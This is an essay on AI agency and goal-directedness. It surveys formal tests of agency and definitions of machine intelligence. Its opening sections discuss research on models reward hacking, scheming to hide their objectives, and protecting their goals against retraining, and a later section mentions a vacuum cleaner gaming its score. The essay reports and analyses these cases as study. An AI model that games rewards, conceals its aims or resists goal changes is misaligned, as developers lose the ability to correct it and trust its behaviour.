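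Whether the goal is the model's *own* depends on how broadly the model pursues it. A few tricks that happened to earn reward would be more like the driver's automatic braking. If the model kept looking for new ways to pass a check when someone blocked the old ones, there would be a stronger case that passing checks is its goal. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's summary of its studies of deceptive AI, reports a July 2026 finding that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them seek reward more. That suggests something broader than a collection of tricks.

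There is evidence against reading too much into a model's misbehaviour. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes a model whose reasoning during reward hacking showed no sign of a malicious character, and further tests for bad goals found none. In an example from OpenAI, a model could correctly recognise that it was in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Such a model is trying to do what it thinks its examiners want, but has misunderstood them.

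In many of these cases the model also has two conflicting borrowed goals, to get the right answer and to obey the rules. OpenAI says in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that scheming, in which a model hides what it is pursuing, is to be expected when training makes models trade off competing objectives. It compares such a model to a stock trader who can earn more by breaking the law. The comparison leaves out that the trader wants the money for himself, whereas the model's developers gave it both the objective and the limits on how to pursue it.

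### Protecting a goal

Some goals may not have an author. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that a language model first learns to talk like an agent by predicting what people write, and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to behave more like one. People wrote the texts and chose the rewards, but perhaps nobody chose the resulting goals. Anthropic distinguishes between a model carrying out a harmful request and a model pursuing "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. "Own" here means that the motivation is not the user's, though it might still come from something the developers taught the model, such as a general concern for others.

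A model might also try to keep its goals when training threatens to change them. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, there is evidence that models sometimes adjust their behavior based on how it will affect later versions of the model, and in some cases they describe these as future versions of themselves. This does not show that they are protecting their goals, but a model that considered such effects could act during training to keep its goals from changing.

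A thermostat does nothing to keep its setting when someone turns the dial. If a model behaved in training so as to keep its goals, its developers could no longer change them just by changing the reward, because the model's present goals would help determine what it learned. It would then resemble the violinist, who might turn down a job she expected to spoil her love of music. The comparison would hold even though the model's goals came from its developers, since the violinist's love of music came from her parents.

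But protecting a goal helps achieve almost any goal, so Fourie could treat it as another consequence of an imposed end. A model that protects its goal might also be trying only to please its developers, in which case it should stop once they make clear that they want to change the goal. An experimenter could tell the model during training that they want this, in terms it had no reason to doubt, and see whether its behaviour changed. If it kept protecting the old goal, neither the developers' present wishes nor a mistake about them could explain why.

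## Deciding from the outside: interpretation and formal tests

People decide that a thing has a goal by watching what it does, and they seldom know how it works or how it came to work that way. Dennett builds on this practice when he argues that a system has beliefs if we can predict it well by treating it as a believer. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to make this idea precise enough to calculate with.

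### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett described three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. An engineer who takes the physical stance towards a thermostat uses the laws of physics and the state of its parts to work out when the circuit will close. If she takes the design stance, she asks what the thermostat is for and assumes that it works properly, so she can predict without opening the case that the heating will come on in a cold room. If she takes the intentional stance, she treats the thermostat as if it were rational. She attributes to it a desire for the room to be at 20 degrees and a belief that the room is colder, and predicts that it will turn on the heating.

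The intentional stance adds little for a thermostat, because the design stance gives the same prediction. It is much more useful for people. In an example from Wong, someone who knows that Krisztina likes Handel can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera puts on *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her body. Dennett imagined a Martian scientist who could calculate everything from physics alone, and argued that even this scientist would miss "real patterns". The Martian could calculate the path of Krisztina's feet to the box office, or the movements of her fingers as she orders by telephone, but would not notice that both are ways of getting to hear Handel.

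On this view, a system acts if treating it as acting captures patterns that other descriptions miss. Dennett can therefore answer Taylor's charge that observers read human purposes into torpedoes. An observer who takes the design stance does rely on what the designers wanted, but one who takes the intentional stance need not, because they attribute to the torpedo whichever goal best predicts its turns.

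The computer scientist Richard Sutton applied the idea to goals. As Matuschak explains in *Rich Sutton*, he defined a goal-seeking system as one that is more usefully understood in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms. Someone who lives in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its circuits. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends partly on how an observer relates to it.

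People can be wrong about whether a thermostat has a goal, because we can check whether it is useful to treat it as having one. A resident who thinks that the thermostat wants her to be comfortable may turn the dial to 30, hoping that a cold room will warm up faster. A simple thermostat only switches the heating on or off, so the higher setting won't speed up the warming.

First impressions are a poor guide to whether something is an agent. Wong cites Heider and Simmel's 1944 demonstration that people attribute agency even to flat geometric shapes that appear to move. A follower of Dennett can reply that the test is whether the attribution helps with prediction, not whether it comes naturally. A viewer who thinks one shape is chasing another should predict where the chaser will go next better than someone who merely extends its path in a straight line.

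### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They set the design stance aside and compared two kinds of explanation. One treats the system as a device, which follows a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an agent, which has a goal and mostly chooses the moves that serve it best. The observer starts by regarding the two as equally likely, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

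*probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D)*

*A* is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and *D* is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device.

Their experiments used a triangle in a grid of squares with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an agent with one of four goals, each to reach a different balloon, or a device following a rule that chose each move from its last move and whatever was in the square ahead. There are about a hundred trillion such rules, even without counting those that involve chance. Some rule will fit almost any path, but the probability of the device explanation is divided among all of them, so finding one that fits adds little support for it.

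In one trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. *A* was about 12 in a million and *D* about 13 in a billion. Both numbers are tiny because any particular path is unlikely, so only their ratio matters. The path was over 900 times as probable under the agent explanation, which put the probability that the triangle was an agent at about 99.9%. The agent explanation was still far more probable when the triangle moved inefficiently, taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

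When the triangle followed the walls, the device explanation was better. Orseau and colleagues remark that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is enough to explain this movement, though one might be tempted to say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals on their list, so the calculation never tested that description. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned to another before reaching it. The device explanation was better if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation was far better if an agent could change goals. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer thinks of and how she assumes agents pursue them.

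It also depends on having only two possible answers. A triangle that moved at random got a 92% probability of being a device, although both explanations predicted its moves poorly.

Following Dennett, Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The part of the program AlphaGo that proposes moves in the game of go is a clearer case. It can play well without looking ahead, reacting only to the position on the board. Describing how it reacts would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short, so on this test a purely reactive system can be an agent.

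Orseau and colleagues also considered an observer who, like the Martian, has unlimited computing power. This observer could describe any agent as a device by including a program that works out what something with a given goal would do. The program has a fixed length, so the advantage of the agent explanation can't grow beyond a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. They suggest taking computing time into account, which would weaken this result. The advantage of explaining behaviour by goals would then depend partly on how hard it is for us to work out the behaviour without them.

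### Changing what a movement does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would behave differently if their behaviour affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper argues against tests that consider only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves as if it wanted to stop the water, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

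They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it tries to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

*0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7*

If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead. The two chances change places, and a mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will try to go left. It should also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, whereas a mouse that merely liked turning right would not switch in either case. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, the mouse that learns should try to go right again.

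The method can also show what the goal is. If the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The same test applies to Scheffler's cat, which crouches at an empty mousehole but would also go after cream. If the cat leaves once mice stop using the hole, but stays when cream stops appearing, it was waiting for a mouse.

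*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), a later work that builds on this definition, describes it as functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that the definition concerns what a system does and not what, if anything, the system experiences.

The test separates some cases that feedback does not. Negative feedback controls a reader's pupils, which widen to let in more light when a room darkens. If wider pupils somehow let in less light, the reflex would presumably keep widening them. But if someone rewired the reader's lamp so that the usual switch turned it off, she would soon stop pressing that switch. Unlike the reflex, the reader changes her method when its effects change.

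Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat, first by itself and then together with the process that created it. Suppose an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat unchanged. When the room is too cold, the thermostat closes the circuit, which starts the cooler and makes the room colder. The thermostat will do this for as long as it has power, so by itself it is not an agent. But if the designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would have built it to close the circuit when the room was too warm. The larger system of thermostat and creation process would therefore have behaved differently, so it is an agent.

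This second result shows very little about the thermostat. A clock passes the test in the same way, since clockmakers would have cut different gears if the day were twenty hours long. So does a thrown stone, if we include the boy who threw it, since he would have aimed differently in a strong wind. In each case, a person does the adapting. The movement of the clock or stone has extended purposefulness, and the test detects the people whose purposes it serves.

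The point of including the creation process is clearer when that process is automatic. Kenton and colleagues say that most programs trained by reinforcement learning would change their policy only if retrained in a different environment. The trained program by itself is therefore usually not an agent, but the training system is, because it adjusts the program to each new environment without anyone having to redesign it. Butlin, by contrast, credits the game-playing program DQN with goals even after its learning has stopped. The two views differ on whether the training that shaped DQN's play still counts once the program can no longer change.

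A thermostat could pass the test on its own if it learned to reverse its rule when closing the circuit kept making the room colder. It would then be an agent in this sense, though its goal would come from someone else.

### How well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. This score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

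To make the prediction, we need to know how something with that goal would behave. It might be skilled or clumsy, so the measure considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, it takes the behaviour that succeeds exactly that often and is otherwise as random as it can be. In the technical sense this is the behaviour with the highest entropy, and choosing it avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. The score comes from whichever of these models predicts the system best:

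*score = average log of the probability the model gave to each choice − log of the probability under random guessing*

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, the mouse can see it, and there is no ice. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away. Its average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

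If a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, a thermostat that always switches the heating the right way scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. If a cooler then replaces the heater, the thermostat makes the wrong choice every time but still scores 0.69. A system that always fails is as predictable as one that always succeeds, and MacDermott and colleagues chose to score them alike, although they mention that the score could be made negative for failure. The measure therefore misses the thermostat's failure to respond to the change, which Kenton's test detects.

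MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. The best behaviour scored 37.8 for that goal when the region was a single square, but only 16.8 when it was three squares long, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at anything. A low score may thus mean only that the goal was easy, or that the observer has not thought of the right goal.

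The score depends heavily on which results the observer measures. If goals can concern a system's own outputs, anything that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score. A clock, for example, would be perfectly directed at putting its hands where it puts them. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it produces would not be very insightful. The observer has to look for a goal in the effects of the text.

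### Five traces of intention

All the calculations so far require some idea of what the system's goal might be. *The structure of intentional action* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2026) tries to avoid this requirement. It draws five features of intentional action from neuroscience and expresses each as a measure of information, which an observer can estimate from a record of what a system did and what was happening around it.

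- Conflict is how uncertain the next action remains when we know the surroundings. If two actions are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit.
- Control is how far the system acts against distractions. Suppose a woman walks straight to work on 90% of mornings, but on only 45% of those when there is a banknote on the pavement. If she sees a banknote and walks on, she has done something half as likely as usual, which counts as one bit.
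- Memory is how much the system's past actions tell us about its next one.
- Endogeny means roughly that the action comes from within. The measure is how much any single event tells us about the next action, and this should be close to zero.
- Complexity is how much several events tell us together beyond what they tell us separately. If a system acts only when exactly one of two lights is on, either light alone may tell us nothing, but the pair tells us everything.

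None of the measures is enough by itself. Throwing a die to choose among many actions creates a lot of uncertainty, but it does not make the choice intentional. Similarly, a high score for memory does not show that a system remembers anything. A thermostat's heating often stays on for several minutes, so its recent behaviour helps to predict what it will do next, but only because rooms warm up slowly. The measure of endogeny should reveal this, since one temperature reading is enough to predict the thermostat's switching.

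Pandžić and colleagues expect a reflex to score low on nearly every measure, and a program that plans with a model of its surroundings to score high on memory, endogeny and complexity. They have not yet tested these predictions, and they set no exact thresholds for counting an action as intentional.

The raised arm is a problem for this account. A woman who waves whenever she sees her friend does so intentionally, but one event, the friend's appearance, predicts her wave very well. There is little conflict and little endogeny, so the clearest example of an action looks rather like a reflex. One could reply that seeing a friend combines several things, such as a face, a coat and a way of walking, none of which would be enough alone, so the wave scores well for complexity. But an observer can treat the friend's appearance as one event or several, and the score depends on which she chooses.

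The four methods give quite different results for a thermostat considered by itself:

| Proposal | What it asks | Result for the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Does a goal explain the behaviour better than a rule? | Borderline: the two explanations are about equally simple |
| Kenton and colleagues | Would it behave differently if its behaviour had different effects? | Not an agent |
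| MacDermott and colleagues | How much better does a goal predict it than guessing? | The highest possible score in a choice between two options |
| Pandžić and colleagues | Does its behaviour carry the traces of intention? | Probably low, as for a reflex |

These results are consistent. A thermostat's switching is equally easy to predict from a goal or a rule, and it would stay the same if it had different effects. Someone could accept all of this and still ask whether the thermostat acts. Only Kenton's test comes close to distinguishing having a goal from merely producing a result, and even that test depends on what we take the system to be.

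### Where the system ends

The thermostat failed Kenton's test alone and passed it with its designers, although nothing about the device had changed. The observer had only drawn its edge in a different place. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalises from cases like this. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame, made up of four commitments that an observer has to bring along:

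- a boundary between what belongs to the system and what is outside it;
- a way of telling whether the system is the cause of what it does, such as a set of variables to consider;
- a principle for deciding whether it is meaningfully pursuing a goal;
- a choice of which changes in its behaviour count as adapting.

All four affect the thermostat. The boundary may include the heater, the person who turns the dial or the designers. The heating may come on because of the switch or because of the person who set it. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" may or may not be a goal in the required sense. The thermostat adapts constantly if adapting means turning the heating on and off in response to the temperature, but it never adapts if that means changing the rule it follows.

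Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable represents a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model. If the observer leaves out the cheese and records only where the mouse goes, their method will identify the mouse's position as a goal in itself. MacDermott and colleagues add that Kenton's method needs someone to label certain variables as settings that govern how the others behave. The method classifies the same mouse as an agent only if those labels are present.

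The number of agents can also vary with how a system is modelled. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward each move will bring and an actor that chooses moves using those estimates. A detailed model of the system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model that leaves out their interaction contains one. In another example, a person and a robot work towards the same goal, and the method wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The warehouse computer that directs forty other robots raises the same problem, so a formal method does not automatically settle how many agents there are.

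Perhaps we could discover a system's boundary instead of choosing it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* proposes that an entity is a pattern, extended in space and time, in which every part makes all the others more probable. Half a living organism is much rarer than a whole one, so when we find one part we can expect the rest. A soap bubble also has this property, so the property is at most one of several requirements for being an agent. On this approach, a thermostat's casing and switch would probably belong to the same entity, and its designers, who may no longer be alive, probably would not. But the calculation is impractical for large systems without approximation, and the proposal defines action and perception but not the pursuit of a goal.

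Even without such a method, the choice of frame is less arbitrary than it sounds. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we choose, her speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, once we decide to consider the thermostat without its designers, an experiment can show whether it adapts. Our question often decides the frame as well. If we want to know whether this device acts, it is irrelevant that its designers would have adapted. If we want to know whether a trained program will keep doing what it does after its surroundings change, we need to know whether it is still being trained.

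### Strings and recordings

Wong raises a deeper objection to deciding from behaviour. If a system met strict behavioural criteria, but we opened it and found no structure that could plausibly support agency, Wong thinks we would surely withdraw our judgement that it acts. If so, behaviour is only evidence of agency, and agency itself consists partly in something else.

The triangle in *Agents and Devices* supports this objection. The experimenter could make it follow any sequence of moves. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation gave a 99.9% probability that it was an agent. But the triangle wasn't steering itself, just as Frankfurt's spider isn't when a boy pulls its strings. A goal explains the path very well, but that goal may have belonged to the person who chose the path.

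Kenton's test deals with one version of this problem. If the triangle's moves come from a recording and we move the balloon, the triangle will still go to where the balloon used to be. But if a person is moving the triangle as we watch, it will follow the balloon to its new place and pass the test. Moving the balloon again, however often, won't show that the person did the adapting. To find that out, we have to trace what causes the triangle's movements.

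A defender of Dennett can say that the intentional stance works well here, as long as we take it towards the person and the triangle together. That is true, but we included the person because of information about how the triangle works. The researchers who devised the behavioural measures also see some need to look inside. MacDermott and colleagues say that studying a network's internal workings might reveal which results it is directed at, and more reliably when circumstances change, although they considered such methods immature in 2024. They plan to apply their measure to a network's internal states as well as to its behaviour.

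The objection is strongest when the inner structure shows that something else was responsible for the movements, such as a puppeteer, a recording or a lucky accident. An unfamiliar structure alone gives it less support, as Wong's own warning against chauvinism about architecture implies.

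## What counts as an action in definitions of intelligence

The usual definitions of machine intelligence are based on how well an agent acts on its surroundings. If nothing a machine does is an action, these definitions don't apply to machines, so it matters what "action" means in them.

### Agents in the textbooks

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and hands, and a robot has cameras and motors. A program receives keystrokes and files, and acts by displaying text, writing files or sending data over a network. In principle, a table that pairs every possible history of inputs with an action describes everything an agent does. In the chapter's simplest example, a vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares. It sucks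 up the dirt if its square is dirty, and otherwise moves to the other square.

A rational agent chooses the action that it can expect to score highest on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. The designer has to choose the measure carefully, because a vacuum cleaner that earned points for the amount of dirt it collected would do best by dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again. The designer also lists the available actions, which for the vacuum cleaner are moving left, moving right and sucking. A real vacuum cleaner also hums and warms the air, but these outputs are not on the list, and the chapter gives no rule for deciding what belongs there.

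Russell and Norvig acknowledge that their definition could cover even a pocket calculator, which one could view as an agent that chooses to display 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but they write that this would hardly help us understand the calculator. They offer the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. The remark still appears in the 2022 edition, as quoted in I2AI's course notes *Environments & Agents*. Gini (2019) goes further in *Introduction to Intelligent Agents*, writing that if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, every program is an agent.

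David Poole and Alan Mackworth accept an even simpler agent in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their textbook. They describe an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, and give the thermostat as an example. A thermostat fits this description only if comparing two temperatures counts as reasoning. It has embedded preferences, such as keeping the room pleasant, but arguably does not know that it has them. Poole and Mackworth add that an agent's preferences are often its designer's, though some agents acquire preferences while running.

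Poole and Mackworth treat whether an agent is purposive as a modelling assumption, so a dog may have goals in one model and be part of the environment in another. They too include the "primitive actions" an agent is capable of in its description, but do not explain what makes something a primitive action.

In the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) finds a tension between how AI researchers and philosophers talk about agents, because AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. This difference in vocabulary matters because some definitions of intelligence use the word "agent".

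### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence uses the concept of action. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. Most described an individual who deals with an environment that is not fully known and succeeds at something there. Legg and Hutter condensed this to "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

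To make the sentence precise, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns to send each other signals. The agent's signals are its actions, and each of the environment's signals contains an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and, if right, keeps the coins, which are worth a dollar together. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds.

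An agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment. In slightly simplified notation:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

- *π* is the agent, which is simply a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of signals.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so this number lies between 0 and 1.
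- *K(μ)* is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- *Σ* means that we add up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate in this sense, and *Υ*, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

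There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think intelligent beings prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8.

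| | Reward in the simple environment (weight 1/2) | Reward in the complex environment (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 |
| Policy B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 + 0.1125 = 0.4125 |

Policy A scores as more intelligent, although policy B has the higher plain average, 0.75 against 0.55. A narrow specialist does badly for a similar reason. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov, but Legg and Hutter point out that it would have been useless if someone had changed the rules, whereas Kasparov would still have played well. Chess is only one fairly complex environment among many, so Deep Blue's score is very low. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher.

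*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two problems with the measure. First, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. Second, the score depends on the reference computer. If another computer needed 3 bits for the first environment in the table and 1 bit for the second, policy A would score 0.2125 and policy B 0.525, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter had already argued that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, and only a few for any reasonable computer. A few extra bits matter little for very complex environments, but the measure gives most weight to simple ones, where they make a large difference. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

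### A list that somebody else draws up

These objections concern how to add up the results. The formula also takes the set of possible actions as given. Legg and Hutter give left, right, up and down as an example of such a set, and allow the agent to be anything that produces these kinds of signals, including a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. They never say which of the person's outputs belong in the set.

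Suppose a tester replaces the keyboard with a heart monitor, so that each heartbeat sends a signal. In an environment that rewards a steady rhythm, a healthy sleeper would do very well. The mathematics is the same, and each heartbeat now counts as an action. The formula therefore does not distinguish pressing a button from having a pulse, a difference that a theory of action is supposed to explain.

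The mathematics does not even determine which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines agents and environments as rules of the same form, and points out that exchanging the set of actions and the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. One could describe a room as acting on its thermostat by sending it temperatures, just as we normally describe the thermostat as acting on the room. Legg and Hutter's version is less symmetrical because only the environment sends rewards, but the person who sets up the model decides this too.

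*Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects that this framework assumes that the boundary between an agent and its environment, and their possible interactions, are already fixed, although intelligent agents do not appear ready-made. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, work by Jiang illustrates that the best policy for a learning system can depend on where we draw that boundary.

Legg and Hutter could fairly answer that they set out to compare agents, not to identify them. But then nobody can use a high score to show that a machine acts, because whoever calculated the score had already decided which outputs to treat as actions.

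### Too many actions or a circle

There seem to be two ways to complete the definition, and both have problems. If every output is an action, then thermostats, calculators and sleepers' hearts all act. Calling an output an action then excludes nothing, so "intelligent action" needs a further filter. Legg and Hutter have one, since an agent must succeed in a wide range of environments to score well. But their filter doesn't depend on the word "action", so someone could accept a booking program's high score and still deny that the program did anything.

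The other way is to require understanding, as many theories of action do. For Davidson, an agent must have beliefs and reasons. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier also wants AI researchers to adopt a narrower notion of agent, closer to the one in philosophy, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". But if we have to know whether a machine acts before we can say that it is intelligent, this requirement means we first have to know whether it understands. The definition of intelligence would then presuppose understanding, which is a large part of what people hope it will explain.

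*Philosophy of AI* (2025), a survey by Vincent Müller, shows how easily a definition of intelligence can become circular. Müller begins with the intuitive idea that intelligence is an ability that "underlies intelligent action". He immediately removes the circularity by explaining intelligent action in terms of goals and success, and cites Legg and Hutter's definition. Later, he calls it an open question whether anything nonliving can have "real goals" of the kind that choice and responsibility require. Such goals would have value for the system, and the system would recognise them as important after reflection. If the definition of intelligence required goals that are real in this sense, it would also require reflection.

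A third possibility is that action requires more than an output but less than understanding. A spider that guides its own legs meets Frankfurt's condition, whether or not it understands anything. On that view, we could first find out whether a warehouse robot guides its movements and then ask how well it achieves goals by moving as it does, so the explanation would not be circular. It would also fit Chai and Railton's observation that people solve problems by taking action, alone or together, because acting could then help explain how a creature becomes good at solving problems. Anyone who thinks that every action is intentional will reject this proposal, and most writers on machine intelligence have tried other solutions.

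### Behaviour in place of action

One of these is to define intelligence without mentioning action. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, wants a notion that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers can share, so it must not favour any species, any origin or any inner mechanism. He calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough:

- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
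- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate in light of goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or changed appropriately by past dealings with the world.

If a cat finds another way into the kitchen after someone locks the cat flap, and tries the new way first the next day, it shows something of all four. A thermostat is not intelligent, because it does only one thing and never learns. A program that only recognises objects in pictures is not intelligent either, however accurate it is. Coelho Mollo says that Deep Blue's winning moves may be rational within chess without making Deep Blue an intelligent system.

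Coelho Mollo prefers a threshold for intelligence, though a vague one. Generality and flexibility come in degrees, so one could instead call nearly everything intelligent and bacteria just less intelligent than people. But if bacteria turn out to process information or maintain themselves in the right way, scientists can already call them cognitive, and calling them slightly intelligent as well would add hardly any information.

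This avoids the circle because behaviour is a broader category than action, and we can observe a creature's behaviour without first deciding whether it understands. The philosopher Ned Block objected to such definitions by imagining a machine that looks up a sensible response to every possible input in a gigantic table. It would behave just like an intelligent person, but Block thought it clearly had no intelligence. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that a working test for real systems need not work in contrived cases.

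The reply is reasonable for Block's machine but does not help with a robot that a skilled operator steers from another room. The robot raises the same problem as the triangle that a person moves. Only the condition that behaviour should suit the system's *own* goals could exclude the robot, and we have to know about the operator to apply it. So Coelho Mollo still needs to distinguish a machine's own goals from someone else's, even after removing the word "action" from the definition of intelligence.

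### Acting without being intelligent

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Luciano Floridi (2023) attributes action to language models but not intelligence. He argues that they do not think, reason or understand. They work on the form of texts, not their meaning, yet they often succeed where people would need to understand. He concludes that we have "liberated agency from intelligence".

Some of Floridi's evidence is out of date. In early 2023, ChatGPT failed when he asked it to name Laura's mother's only daughter, a riddle current models solve easily. But better answers alone would not change his mind, because his claim is about how the models produce them. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture, he still describes AI as a new kind of agency that works without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

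For Floridi, an output counts as agency only if the system can learn to improve it. A wave changes a beach but cannot learn to improve its effect. A program trained by reinforcement learning can, so it has a kind of agency that the wave lacks. An ordinary thermostat would lack it too. Because the standard doesn't require understanding, Floridi avoids a circular definition without counting every output as agency.

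Floridi's account may still be too broad. In earlier work with J. W. Sanders, he proposed interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity as the criteria for an artificial agent. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's tentacles also meet these criteria, although we should not call each tentacle an agent. If that is right, the criteria do not separate what an animal does from what one of its parts does. Burge faced the same difficulty with pupils and shivering.

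Striano remarks in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether Floridi has separated agency from intelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. If being intelligent means understanding, a successful agent may lack it. But Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to succeed at many different things, so a program that acted successfully across enough environments would be intelligent by definition. van Lier nearly reverses Floridi's verdict, since she rejects the claim that language models lack intelligence but doubts that they are agents. A well-written paragraph from a model would not settle the dispute between them.

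Floridi's position also implies that a program can act, and even act well, without this being evidence that it is intelligent.

### Otto in Manhattan

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that an agent seldom has this disposition alone. A battery, a wire and a socket can together light a bulb, but none can do so alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole set. Barack and Jaegle hold that intelligence similarly belongs to an agent together with its context.

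Barack and Jaegle's main examples are three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wants to walk from his hotel to a museum in Manhattan. He takes wrong turns, but the streets form a grid, so he eventually gets there. Notto makes the same journey with a notebook of directions and arrives much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone on a walk in the woods, where there are no streets to follow, and wanders at random without finding his car. From these cases, Barack and Jaegle conclude that the notebook and the street grid are part of what is intelligent.

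Barack and Jaegle raise the objection that needing something does not make it part of you. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. They suggest excluding from the intelligent system whatever a person needs for every kind of task. Otto needs oxygen to walk to the museum, but also to play tennis or do sums, so oxygen is excluded. The street grid helps him only with finding his way, so it is part of the system.

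Barack and Jaegle compare Fred, a Stone Age craftsman who has spent years learning to make axes, with George, who produces tool parts in the year 3000 by pressing a few buttons. In their view, it makes no sense to ask which man is more intelligent, because they perform different tasks in different contexts. If Barack and Jaegle are right, Legg and Hutter are mistaken to measure intelligence on a single scale.

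Locating intelligence beyond the individual does not explain what an action is. Barack and Jaegle say they presuppose the agent, which they define minimally as a policy that turns states and rewards into actions, together with whatever carries out the policy. They also use "act" very broadly. A thermostat with a fixed rule comes close to being an agent by this definition, although it receives no rewards. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle go further in one respect by denying that even agency is purely a property of an individual.

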